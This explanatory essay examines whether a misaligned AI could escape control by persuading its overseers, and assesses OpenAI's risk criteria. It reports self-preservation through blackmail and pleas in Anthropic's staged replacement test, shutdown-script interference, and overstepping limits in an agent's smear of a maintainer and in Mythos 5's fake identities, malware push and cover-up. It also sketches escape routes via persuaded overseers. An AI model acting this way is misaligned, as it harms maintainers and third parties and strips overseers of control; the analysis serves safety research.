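Barnes suggested that such models could exist for a while, because a developer can train a model to persuade using conversations that last minutes or hours, whereas learning to carry out plans over months is much harder. She argued that once AI systems can plan far better than people, manipulation is just one of many tools they might use, and it makes more sense to worry about power-seeking in general. She also warned that the time between these two stages might be short.

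### The case that people and institutions would resist

One reason for skepticism is Barnes's point that evolution should have left us with some resistance to persuasion, because people who did whatever a persuasive stranger wanted would have fared badly. Most of us ignore most advertisements. A model recruiting helpers for a risky scheme would need much more from them than a change of opinion, and would also need them to keep quiet.

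A large gain in intelligence also may not bring an equally large gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this objection to Bostrom in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom compared a superintelligent computer and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse, where the elephant has a vastly bigger brain but does not rule over the mouse.

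Institutions add protections that individuals lack. They divide authority, keep records and employ people whose job is to be suspicious. Carlsmith gives the example of a lab that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. He thinks more serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that other AI systems might help people spot the misbehavior. He considers it far from certain that AI systems seeking power on a large scale would get it.

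But Karnofsky does not think these corrections are sure to work. As systems get better at predicting which misbehavior people will catch, we may see fewer failures and wrongly conclude that developers have fixed the problem. Some companies may also keep using systems they know are risky, because the systems are profitable or a competitor is using them. He expects warning signs before any takeover, but he notes that revolutions have warning signs too, and people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

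The skeptics are most convincing when a chatbot must persuade helpers to break the law or leaders to suddenly reverse a major policy. Both actions are risky and conspicuous, and a single report can ruin the plan. The skeptics' case is much weaker when the model only needs to stay in use. Barnes's evolutionary argument concerns short conversations with parties people don't trust, so it doesn't apply to a model that a team has relied on for a year. Leaving that model running also looks normal, so people may see nothing to report.

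## Can today's models win people over, and have they gained from it?

Chatbots can reliably change people's minds in experiments, and in text conversations they now do it better than champion debaters. But in nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for. There is much less evidence on whether a model would try to persuade people without being told to, and whether it would gain anything by doing so. That evidence consists mainly of one staged test and a handful of real incidents.

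### A model with a goal but no orders to manipulate

Google DeepMind ran the large experiment that comes closest to the loss-of-control question. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, investing or health supplements, gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, and then joined one of three groups at random:

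- The *cards* group read six short cards that favored one side, and did not talk to an AI.
- The *manipulation* group chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as playing on fear or guilt.
- The *goal-only* group chatted with the same model, which again had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to make up information or deceive anyone.

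Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus payment. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only at the end.

The goal-only group matters most here. A propagandist can order a model to manipulate people, but a misaligned model would have only an aim and would have to choose its own methods. Because the researchers supplied the aim, the experiment can show how a model pursues a goal it already has, but not whether it would develop one that nobody intended.

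The percentages below come from the study's raw counts. The rows on switching sides include only people who started on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition for the side the cards or model favored | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Switched to the other investment fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
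| Staked bonus money on their investment choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investing, the model did almost as well when given only a goal as when told to manipulate. The only significant difference was in how often it strengthened people's existing investment preferences (42% against 49%). On health, the goal-only model did no better than the cards and was worse at strengthening existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it stiff on medical subjects, and participants did find it repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from other users, were also unusually convincing.

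The goal-only model still used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies about policy, compared with 30.3% for the model told to use them. These tactics don't necessarily violate the instruction not to deceive, since a writer can play on someone's guilt without stating anything false. The 8.8% is also rough, because the researchers counted the tactics with another language model, which was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

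They also simulated conversations in which a second model played the participant, this time adding a version of Gemini that was only supposed to help the person decide. That version used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the version with a hidden goal and 64.5% for the version ordered to manipulate. Giving the model a side to argue for made it roughly twelve times as likely to use these tactics, even though nobody had asked for them. For the loss-of-control argument, this may be the most worrying result in the study, although no humans took part in these conversations.

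Many of the real participants don't seem to have suspected much. In the goal-only policy group, the chatbot was trying to persuade people of a position the researchers had picked, but people leaned toward agreeing that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 5. People who think a chatbot is trying to help them have little reason to report it.

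Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably change more minds. People were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded when it disparaged some other group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt in response to stubborn participants. Still, a developer that counts manipulative tactics could judge a model differently from one that counts changed minds.

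DeepMind treats this as research on misuse. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the work as simulating misuse by explicitly prompting the AI to manipulate people, and connects it to the manipulation threshold in DeepMind's safety framework. But about a third of the participants talked to a model that had no such prompt.

Two years earlier, DeepMind had run tests that look more like the start of an AI's escape. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) describes tests in which Gemini 1.0 models chatted with paid volunteers. In some, the model tried to get the volunteers to like it, give up bonus money or believe something false. In others, it tried to get them to click a suspicious link or run unfamiliar code. The researchers found early signs of these skills but no strong dangerous capability. The results are dated because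 the models are several generations old, but the link and code tasks are still a useful template for a loss-of-control test because they measure whether a person does something unsafe at a model's request.

### How models compare with skilled humans

Most other research on AI persuasion concerns political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, while it tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written, and over a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

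The researchers also found that larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computing power adding about 1.6 points. Further training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were presumably the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

In another test, the researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one that scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

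A developer therefore can't infer how persuasive a model is from its size or general ability. A routine change in training might unintentionally make the model noticeably more persuasive, and the developer would find out only by testing. This is a good argument for measuring persuasion regularly, whether it's a person or an AI that might later exploit it.

Personal information about the participants, on the other hand, added less than half a point. This counts somewhat against the fear that a model will win people over by profiling them. But the model had only a short questionnaire and a few minutes with each person, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has worked with the same engineer for a year.

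Newer trials have compared models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with about 13 for the AI, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated results for individual persuaders, and no human scored above the AI average.

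They then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, where it only tied with the coached debaters. Normally the AI answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants whose partner said more false things were barely more likely to feel that it had made things up.

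These results suggest that a model could give the engineer overseeing it more plausible technical claims than she has time to check, and she might not notice which were false. They also suggest a simple defense: if much of a model's persuasive edge depends on volume, a company could limit how much the model may write in requests for important things, such as wider permissions. Nobody in this study tested that on engineers, and a short false statement from a trusted assistant could still be enough to persuade them.

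Changing people's opinions may not be enough to make them act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 people in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between how much the AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their actions.

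This supports Stein-Perlman's distinction between changing views and manipulating people, and suggests OpenAI's old tests could have missed a model that was good at getting people to do things.

In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

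Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A model that needs helpers to stay loyal for a year would therefore have to keep in touch with them, which gives its developer more chances to notice. Fading matters much less when a model needs an engineer to approve a single request, because she only has to stay convinced until she approves it.

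The participants in all these trials were paid volunteers with little to lose. Giving away a few pence of a bonus is very different from breaking a security rule at work. The researchers warn that results may differ when the stakes are higher or when the two sides already know each other. The trials make it hard to argue that current models can't persuade people, but they don't show that a model could talk a trained security team out of doing its job.

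### Pleas and blackmail in a staged test

Anthropic has tested what a model does when its own future is at stake. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's description of the test from the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

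Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, it did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values, and more often when they did not. Anthropic had designed the test to allow only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

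In this case a model tried to pressure an engineer into keeping it running so that it would not be replaced. It gained nothing, because the engineer did not exist. The test therefore measured the model's inclinations in one very particular situation, not whether a real engineer would have given in. Fortune (2025) fairly called the test "fictional and highly contrived", because the prompt had drawn the model's attention to its goals and its inbox contained emails revealing a secret affair.

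Although the blackmail got the headlines, the pleas may be more relevant to how a model could stay deployed. Blackmail is easy to recognize as misbehavior, and a victim who reports it would probably get the model shut down sooner. A polite, well-argued email to the right executive breaks no rule and might work. Some tests of manipulation would miss both behaviors. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, treat coercion as separate from manipulation, and an honest plea is not manipulative.

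*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines how much can be concluded from this test and others like it. It accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether the existing evidence is enough to support the much stronger claim that future models will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe.

It also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told models partway through a series of problems that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. Some models interfered with the script, but the paper points out that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. When DeepMind researchers clarified the instructions by explaining to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared.

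This finding seriously challenges the view that these tests reveal a survival instinct. If a clearer instruction removes the behavior, the model may just have been confused about which of its instructions took priority. But the finding doesn't automatically apply to the blackmail test, where the model had to invent a threat that nobody had mentioned. Anthropic established that a model may use personal pressure to avoid replacement when a scenario pushes it hard in that direction. The 84% rate comes from a scenario built to produce blackmail, so it doesn't show how often anything similar would happen in ordinary use.

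### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around GPT-4o and did not want to start again, while others described losing a friend or even a partner. They complained on Reddit and other social media, some directly to Sam Altman. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

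OpenAI later said that some of these users had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

In this case, users persuaded OpenAI. There is no evidence that GPT-4o aimed to stay in use or organized the campaign. Yet it got about six more months in ChatGPT, more than any other model described here obtained.

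Training can produce this kind of attachment without the model planning it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, which the company blamed partly on giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback. If a company trains a model to say things people like, some users will become fond of it and object when the company takes it away. A misaligned model with such users would benefit from their loyalty whether or not it had tried to win it.

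The episode makes one pathway to loss of control more believable, in which a model stays deployed because people want to keep it. It doesn't show that a company loses control when its users protest. OpenAI restored the model because it judged that this was good for its customers, and it was still able to retire the model half a year later. Nobody had discovered that GPT-4o was dangerous, and a company might be less accommodating if its safety team were demanding a shutdown. But the shutdown might also be harder than the company expected if many users refused to believe the safety team.

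A persuasion test would probably have missed all of this. GPT-4o did not have to win an argument with anyone at OpenAI, and its Medium rating for persuasion did not indicate how attached its users would become. To anticipate the campaign, someone would have had to study people who had used the model for months.

### Agents that pressed software maintainers

Open-source software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. Anyone can propose a change by submitting a *pull request*. In 2026, AI agents twice pressured maintainers who were preventing them from completing a task.

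In February an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him for prejudice (Willison, 2026). According to 404 Media, the agent wrote that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping. In a summary in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6870*, Shambaugh calls the post a hit piece meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

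The agent was trying to persuade Shambaugh, and perhaps also readers who might pressure him. Its apparent aim was to get its code accepted, which is very different from seeking to survive or gain power. The attack failed, and the request stayed closed, but the agent attracted a great deal of attention.

Shambaugh describes the agent as autonomous and its owner as unknown, so it was unclear what the owner had told it to do. 404 Media cautioned that such agents are overhyped, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the activity was clearly human. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted. It does suggest that an agent with a blog and an internet connection can make trouble for someone who turns it down, and that the victim may be unable to find out who is responsible.

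The second incident is much better documented, because a government body ran the agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project.

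The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities. Levy and colleagues recount that it submitted the code from one account with a harmless-sounding explanation, endorsed it from a second account and sent the maintainer emails urging him to approve it. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas then warned the maintainer that the code would install malware. The agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent. It also used a fake account to try to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code.

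Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". The behavior also closely matches the social engineering that OpenAI tested under persuasion in its 2023 framework.

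But the model was using illegitimate methods to complete a legitimate task that AISI had given it, much like a coding assistant that deletes the tests it is supposed to pass. It was not pursuing an end of its own. This still counts as misalignment, because nobody intended the model to plant malware in a stranger's project, but it is different from seeking power or trying to avoid being shut down.

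AISI gives other reasons for caution. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits, although it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. The instructions did not rule out social engineering. AISI also could not be sure when the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people, or how far it took everything to be part of the test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) gives a harsher account of this last point, based on Anthropic's own assessment, in which the model showed severe overreach and dishonesty.

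Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the test in 9 of its 43 runs. Most of those actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the figure doesn't show that the model tries to manipulate strangers a fifth of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, also went beyond the limits in one of its 35 runs.

The attempt failed in much the way that skeptics of AI takeover would expect. Besides pressing the maintainer, the agent tried to contact people directly, with messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code. A student with no official role in the project's security became suspicious, and his warning helped to ruin the plan. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. If the student had been busy that week, the maintainer would have had to spot the malware himself while two apparently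 independent contributors told him the code was fine.

### What no model has yet done

No model is known to have adopted an aim of its own, won over a group of people and kept them working for it. None of the models described here has obtained money, computing power or wider access by persuading someone. AISI reports no clear sign that behavior like that of Mythos 5 has occurred outside testing.

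The closest case to sustained recruitment involved other AI agents. During the AISI tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. To organize many people, a model has to carry information from one conversation to the next, and these agents found a simple way to do that even though they ran separately. But they did it to solve a hacking puzzle, and no human joined them.

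Researchers have also barely begun to measure how well a model could persuade the people who oversee it. Levy and colleagues have designed experiments in which a model would argue for a wrong answer to a technical question that a person can't easily check alone. So far they have tried the design only with language models in every role, with human tests still to come. They expect current models to have an extremely low tendency to manipulate people by default.

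In the meantime, they asked eight researchers to estimate the danger. On average, the researchers thought that access to a scheming model would raise the chance of a person making a decision that weakens control over AI by about 20 to 30 percentage points. But they disagreed widely, and some who gave lower estimates assumed that monitoring would catch the problem first. Because so few people were asked and their answers weren't based on experiments, the result is best read as a sign that specialists take the possibility seriously.

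Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was not an isolated case. AISI has since built a test for the same behavior with a simulated internet, and Levy and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, showed a similar propensity to deceive users. So models from two developers have deceived people, real or simulated, to finish a task. It remains unknown whether either model would deceive people for an aim that nobody had given it.

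The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. AISI discovered the July incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It has since begun auditing past tests for similar behavior it may have missed. A model that persuaded its overseers to leave it running would not produce unusual traffic.

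## Does persuasion by a misaligned model fail OpenAI's tests for inclusion?

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Nobody has yet seen a model escape human control by persuading people, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

### The five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category if it creates a risk that is:

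- *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* The harm could amount to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools like those of 2021. An outcome also counts as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker.
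- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* Once the outcome occurs, people either feel the severe harm immediately or can no longer avoid it, because there is no feasible remedy.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a capability counts only if it meets all five criteria. This is true for tracked categories, but OpenAI also studies some capabilities that don't meet all five. The last criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow harm can meet it if nobody can repair the damage.

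OpenAI based the criteria partly on the *Frontier AI Framework* that Meta (2025) had adopted ten weeks earlier. Two months after OpenAI's revision, the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gave similar reasons for singling out certain risks. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI consults, and describes threat modeling as working out how "various threat actors might leverage frontier AI", a description that fits propagandists much better than a model acting on its own.

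OpenAI says its capability thresholds cover what a system might do by itself as well as what it might help someone do. Persuasion by a misaligned model is therefore eligible for inclusion, so it makes sense to check it against each of OpenAI's criteria.

### OpenAI's two reasons

OpenAI's first reason was that many of the problems with AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level." This may be true, but whether a risk needs such solutions isn't one of the five criteria. OpenAI also wants society-wide measures against risks that it does track. Its guidelines for models with the most dangerous biological abilities include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and its guidelines for cybersecurity include helping to improve cyberdefense policy. OpenAI still tests its models for both kinds of ability.

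OpenAI's second reason was that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria. It didn't explain why they don't fit, though it gave reasons for its other changes. It began tracking AI self-improvement separately because the risk was plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable". Autonomous replication became a research category because its threat model was not mature enough, and nuclear capabilities became one largely because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

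Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. Mowshowitz thought persuasion must have failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The anonymous researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn in defense of the change emphasized how hard persuasion is to test. OpenAI's wording suggests that severity was the problem, since the company mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence. But OpenAI had listed persuasion among its catastrophic risks in 2023. If severity was the problem, the company had either raised its threshold or changed its mind about how bad persuasion could get, and it didn't say which.

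### How two cases compare

Suppose a government uses a chatbot to spread propaganda before another country's election. Then suppose a misaligned model convinces the staff who oversee it that they can safely monitor it less and leave it running. Both are persuasion, but one meets OpenAI's criteria for inclusion better than the other.

| Criterion | A government's propaganda | A misaligned model that wins over its overseers |
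|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes, though the path to severe harm is longer |
| Measurable | Doubtful | Fails for now |
| Severe | Doubtful for most campaigns | Passes if losing control of a model counts |
| Net new | Passes only because of scale or cost | Passes, because the attacker is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually fails | Passes if nobody is left who is both willing and able to correct the model |

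The plausibility test is easy to meet. Radio broadcasts encouraged the killing during the Rwandan genocide in 1994, so there is a causal path from propaganda to mass death. The path for a misaligned model is more speculative, because the model must first have an unintended aim and then pursue it through persuasion. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, but OpenAI requires only that it can identify a path. It also notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized."

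Severity is harder to judge. Most people who worry about AI propaganda fear a corrupted election or a public that no longer knows what to believe. Neither counts as severe under OpenAI's definition unless it leads to mass casualties or enormous economic losses.

OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026, which lists harmful manipulation, sets a much lower bar. It covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The older definition in the Preparedness Framework requires at least 40 times as many deaths, if "thousands" means 2,000 or more, and at least 200 times as much economic damage. So the inclusion of manipulation in the newer list doesn't mean it would meet the older definition, which still matters because the legal framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework.

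OpenAI already treats loss of control as serious enough to track when self-improvement causes it. One of the dangers it gives for the Critical level of self-improvement is that people may be unable to maintain control of the AI system, and it doesn't estimate how many people would die as a result. If loss of control is severe enough in that case, it should also be severe enough when a misaligned model causes it by winning over its overseers, even though the persuasion itself doesn't kill anyone.

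AI persuasion could count as net new even though propaganda is very old, because OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a lower cost. The low cost of AI persuasion was OpenAI's main worry in 2023. Persuasion by a misaligned model meets the criterion more easily, because in 2021 no AI could have persuaded its overseers in pursuit of its own aims. But almost anything a misaligned model did would be new in this sense, so the criterion can't help OpenAI decide which harms from misaligned models to track.

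The strongest reason to keep persuasion off the tracked list is that it is hard to measure. OpenAI describes tracked categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations". Researchers can measure how much a chatbot changes strangers' opinions, but that is a poor predictor of whether people will even sign a petition, and a worse predictor of catastrophe. To test the misaligned case, they would have to measure how well a model could mislead experienced staff who had worked with it for months, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. OpenAI could therefore reasonably say that persuasion by a misaligned model fails the measurability criterion today, whether or not it meets the other four.

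### Could people undo the harm?

The two cases differ most on whether people can repair the damage. When an influence operation spreads a false story, OpenAI can close the accounts and journalists can expose the lie. If the story helped someone win an election, voters can remove the winner at the next one. These remedies are slow and often incomplete, and they can't bring back anyone killed in a riot the story set off. But many people never believed the story, and they want to respond and have the means to. This is a fair reason to leave most propaganda out of a framework for catastrophes.

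Mowshowitz argued that a misaligned model could take away people's desire to respond. If it convinced the team in charge that an alarming safety test was faulty, nobody would want to use the off switch, even though it would still work.

Whether this harm is irremediable depends on what OpenAI means by a *feasible* remedy, which it doesn't define. If it means any remedy people could physically carry out, the off switch counts and persuasion fails the criterion. Persuasion can pass if a feasible remedy has to be one that someone might actually use. The second reading makes more sense in a safety policy, because a remedy nobody will use doesn't protect anyone.

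That reading can go too far, though. Tobacco companies spent decades persuading people that the evidence against smoking was uncertain. Governments eventually restricted smoking, so the harm was never beyond remedy, even though many people were unwilling to act for a long time. But the persuasion delayed those restrictions, and millions of smokers died in the meantime.

A misaligned model would probably also struggle to keep people persuaded forever. In the experiments on political conversations, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared after five to ten months. Staff also leave, and new colleagues question what others have accepted. OpenAI gave in to the users who wanted GPT-4o back, but retired the model half a year later. If nothing else changes while the overseers are persuaded, they can still shut the model down once the persuasion wears off.

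The danger is that the model might copy itself to servers its overseers don't control, or weaken the software that monitors it, while they are convinced that nothing is wrong. By the time they change their minds, shutting it down may stop only one copy. The argument that the harm is irremediable is therefore strongest when persuasion gives a model enough time to do something permanent. If a model only persuades people and does nothing with that time, they can probably still repair the damage.

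A model's chance of avoiding shutdown through persuasion also depends on the company's rules for ordering one. Suppose ten people oversee a model, and it has a 30% chance of persuading each of them to keep it running, independently of the others. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the model has to persuade all ten, and its chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten must agree to a shutdown, the model has to persuade only one, and its chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

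Real colleagues wouldn't judge independently, so the first figure is much too low. Even so, a developer could make this harm easier to repair by giving each of several people the authority to stop a model alone, especially if some of them never work with it. Critics who call the harm irreversible assume that the developer hasn't done this, or that the model gets around it.

OpenAI has not applied the criterion very strictly elsewhere. As written, it requires that severe harm be immediate or inevitable once the outcome has occurred, but OpenAI accepted self-improvement as "potentially irremediable", with consequences that were hard to predict. The Frontier Model Forum likewise refers to "potentially irreversible" impacts. A misaligned model that wins over its overseers meets this looser standard, because the damage could become permanent even if it usually wouldn't.

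### Does the severe harm come from a later step?

The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that persuasion only contributes to a disaster. After convincing an engineer of something false, a model would still have to do something else to kill thousands of people, such as attack a power grid, and OpenAI already tracks the ability to carry out such attacks. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating applies whether the model would get access by persuading someone or by breaking in.

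This works well against some of the pathways. If a model would have to hack something to do severe harm, then a good cybersecurity test should reveal the danger, and a persuasion test might add little.

But OpenAI tracks other abilities that only contribute to harm. In its main biological threat model, a person makes and releases the weapon, and the AI only helps. Self-improvement doesn't hurt anyone directly either. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity partly because it worries that a model with hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, which could compromise OpenAI's "ability to track and mitigate all other risks." A model that talked staff into ignoring its monitoring alerts would threaten the same ability.

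A defender could answer that these other abilities are harder to replace. A novice may be unable to make a biological weapon without a model's help, whereas a model that can't persuade an engineer to give it access might get it by hacking. But hacking is a poor substitute for persuasion when the aim is to get the developer to keep running the model.

The later step also might not require any ability that OpenAI tracks, because people could take it with weapons and authority they already have. Suppose a defense ministry plans to replace the model that advises it. The model exaggerates a neighboring country's preparations for war, because ministers in a crisis will be too busy to replace their adviser. The ministers order an attack, and thousands die. The model didn't have to hack anything, help with a biological weapon or do AI research.

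This story is far-fetched, since it requires remarkably trusting ministers, and their generals and intelligence agencies would have many chances to contradict the model. But it shows that persuasion could lead to mass death without involving any of OpenAI's three tracked categories. OpenAI could reasonably say that such a path is too unlikely to justify a threshold, but its published reasons don't include a judgment about probability.

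### Why isn't persuasion a research category?

Even if persuasion fails one or more of the five criteria, that doesn't explain why OpenAI left it off the list of research categories, which are capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm."

OpenAI gives two reasons for putting a capability on that list. The first is that the capability needs more research and threat modeling before anyone can measure it rigorously, which describes persuasion by a misaligned model very well. The second is that the capability doesn't cause direct risks itself but could undermine the safeguards OpenAI relies on against risks it tracks. This is almost the same as the reply that persuasion only contributes to a later disaster. These two arguments against tracking persuasion are therefore good arguments for researching it under the framework.

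Adding persuasion to the list would have required OpenAI to do some research and reviews, but not to hold back any model for being too persuasive.

OpenAI did not have to add persuasion, since it says only that it "may decide" to monitor a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm. It might also believe that persuasion can't even contribute to harm on that scale, but that would be surprising, because it had called superhuman persuasion a Critical danger sixteen months earlier. More charitably, OpenAI may have thought its research categories already included the dangerous part of persuasion, since one of them, undermining safeguards, covers deception.

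## Do OpenAI's other risk categories cover it?

OpenAI's other categories cover parts of the danger, including tricking people into giving up access, deceiving overseers and acquiring resources. But none sets a level of influence over people at which OpenAI must act, and most of the relevant clauses apply only if the model is also dangerous in some other way, such as hacking.

### The three closest research categories

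OpenAI defines *long-range autonomy* as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that would be enough to cause one of its High-level harms, such as a cyberattack. The definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed." It would cover an agent that phones a company's help desk, poses as an employee who has forgotten her password, and uses the new password to take over the network.

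But social engineering counts here only as a step in a longer operation. A model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything, but lost track of any task that took more than an hour, would not have long-range autonomy. Persuasion also would not count if it led to no attack, for instance if the model used it only to get its overseers to leave it alone.

*Undermining safeguards* comes closer to covering a model that persuades its overseers. It includes a model's ability and propensity to act against safeguards, and OpenAI's examples include deception and "colluding with oversight models," the AI systems that watch other AI systems. If the people who read a model's safety alerts are part of its safeguards, lying to them about an alert belongs in this category. The collusion example also partly addresses Mowshowitz's worry that a very persuasive model might convince other AI systems.

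Deception is narrower than persuasion, though. When Claude Opus 4 had the choice, it preferred pleading with decision-makers to using blackmail. Such a plea may deceive nobody, but it could still lead an executive to put off a shutdown. A model could also tell its overseers only true things, chosen to make them feel safer than they are. Most people would call that deceptive, but a tester who checked only for false statements would miss it.

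*Autonomous replication and adaptation* is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, whether or not anyone told it to. OpenAI excludes anything a model does using abilities from the tracked categories, so breaking into a data center falls under cybersecurity. That leaves ways of getting resources without hacking, such as earning money, committing fraud or persuading someone to help. Persuasion should therefore be central to this category, but the definition doesn't mention it.

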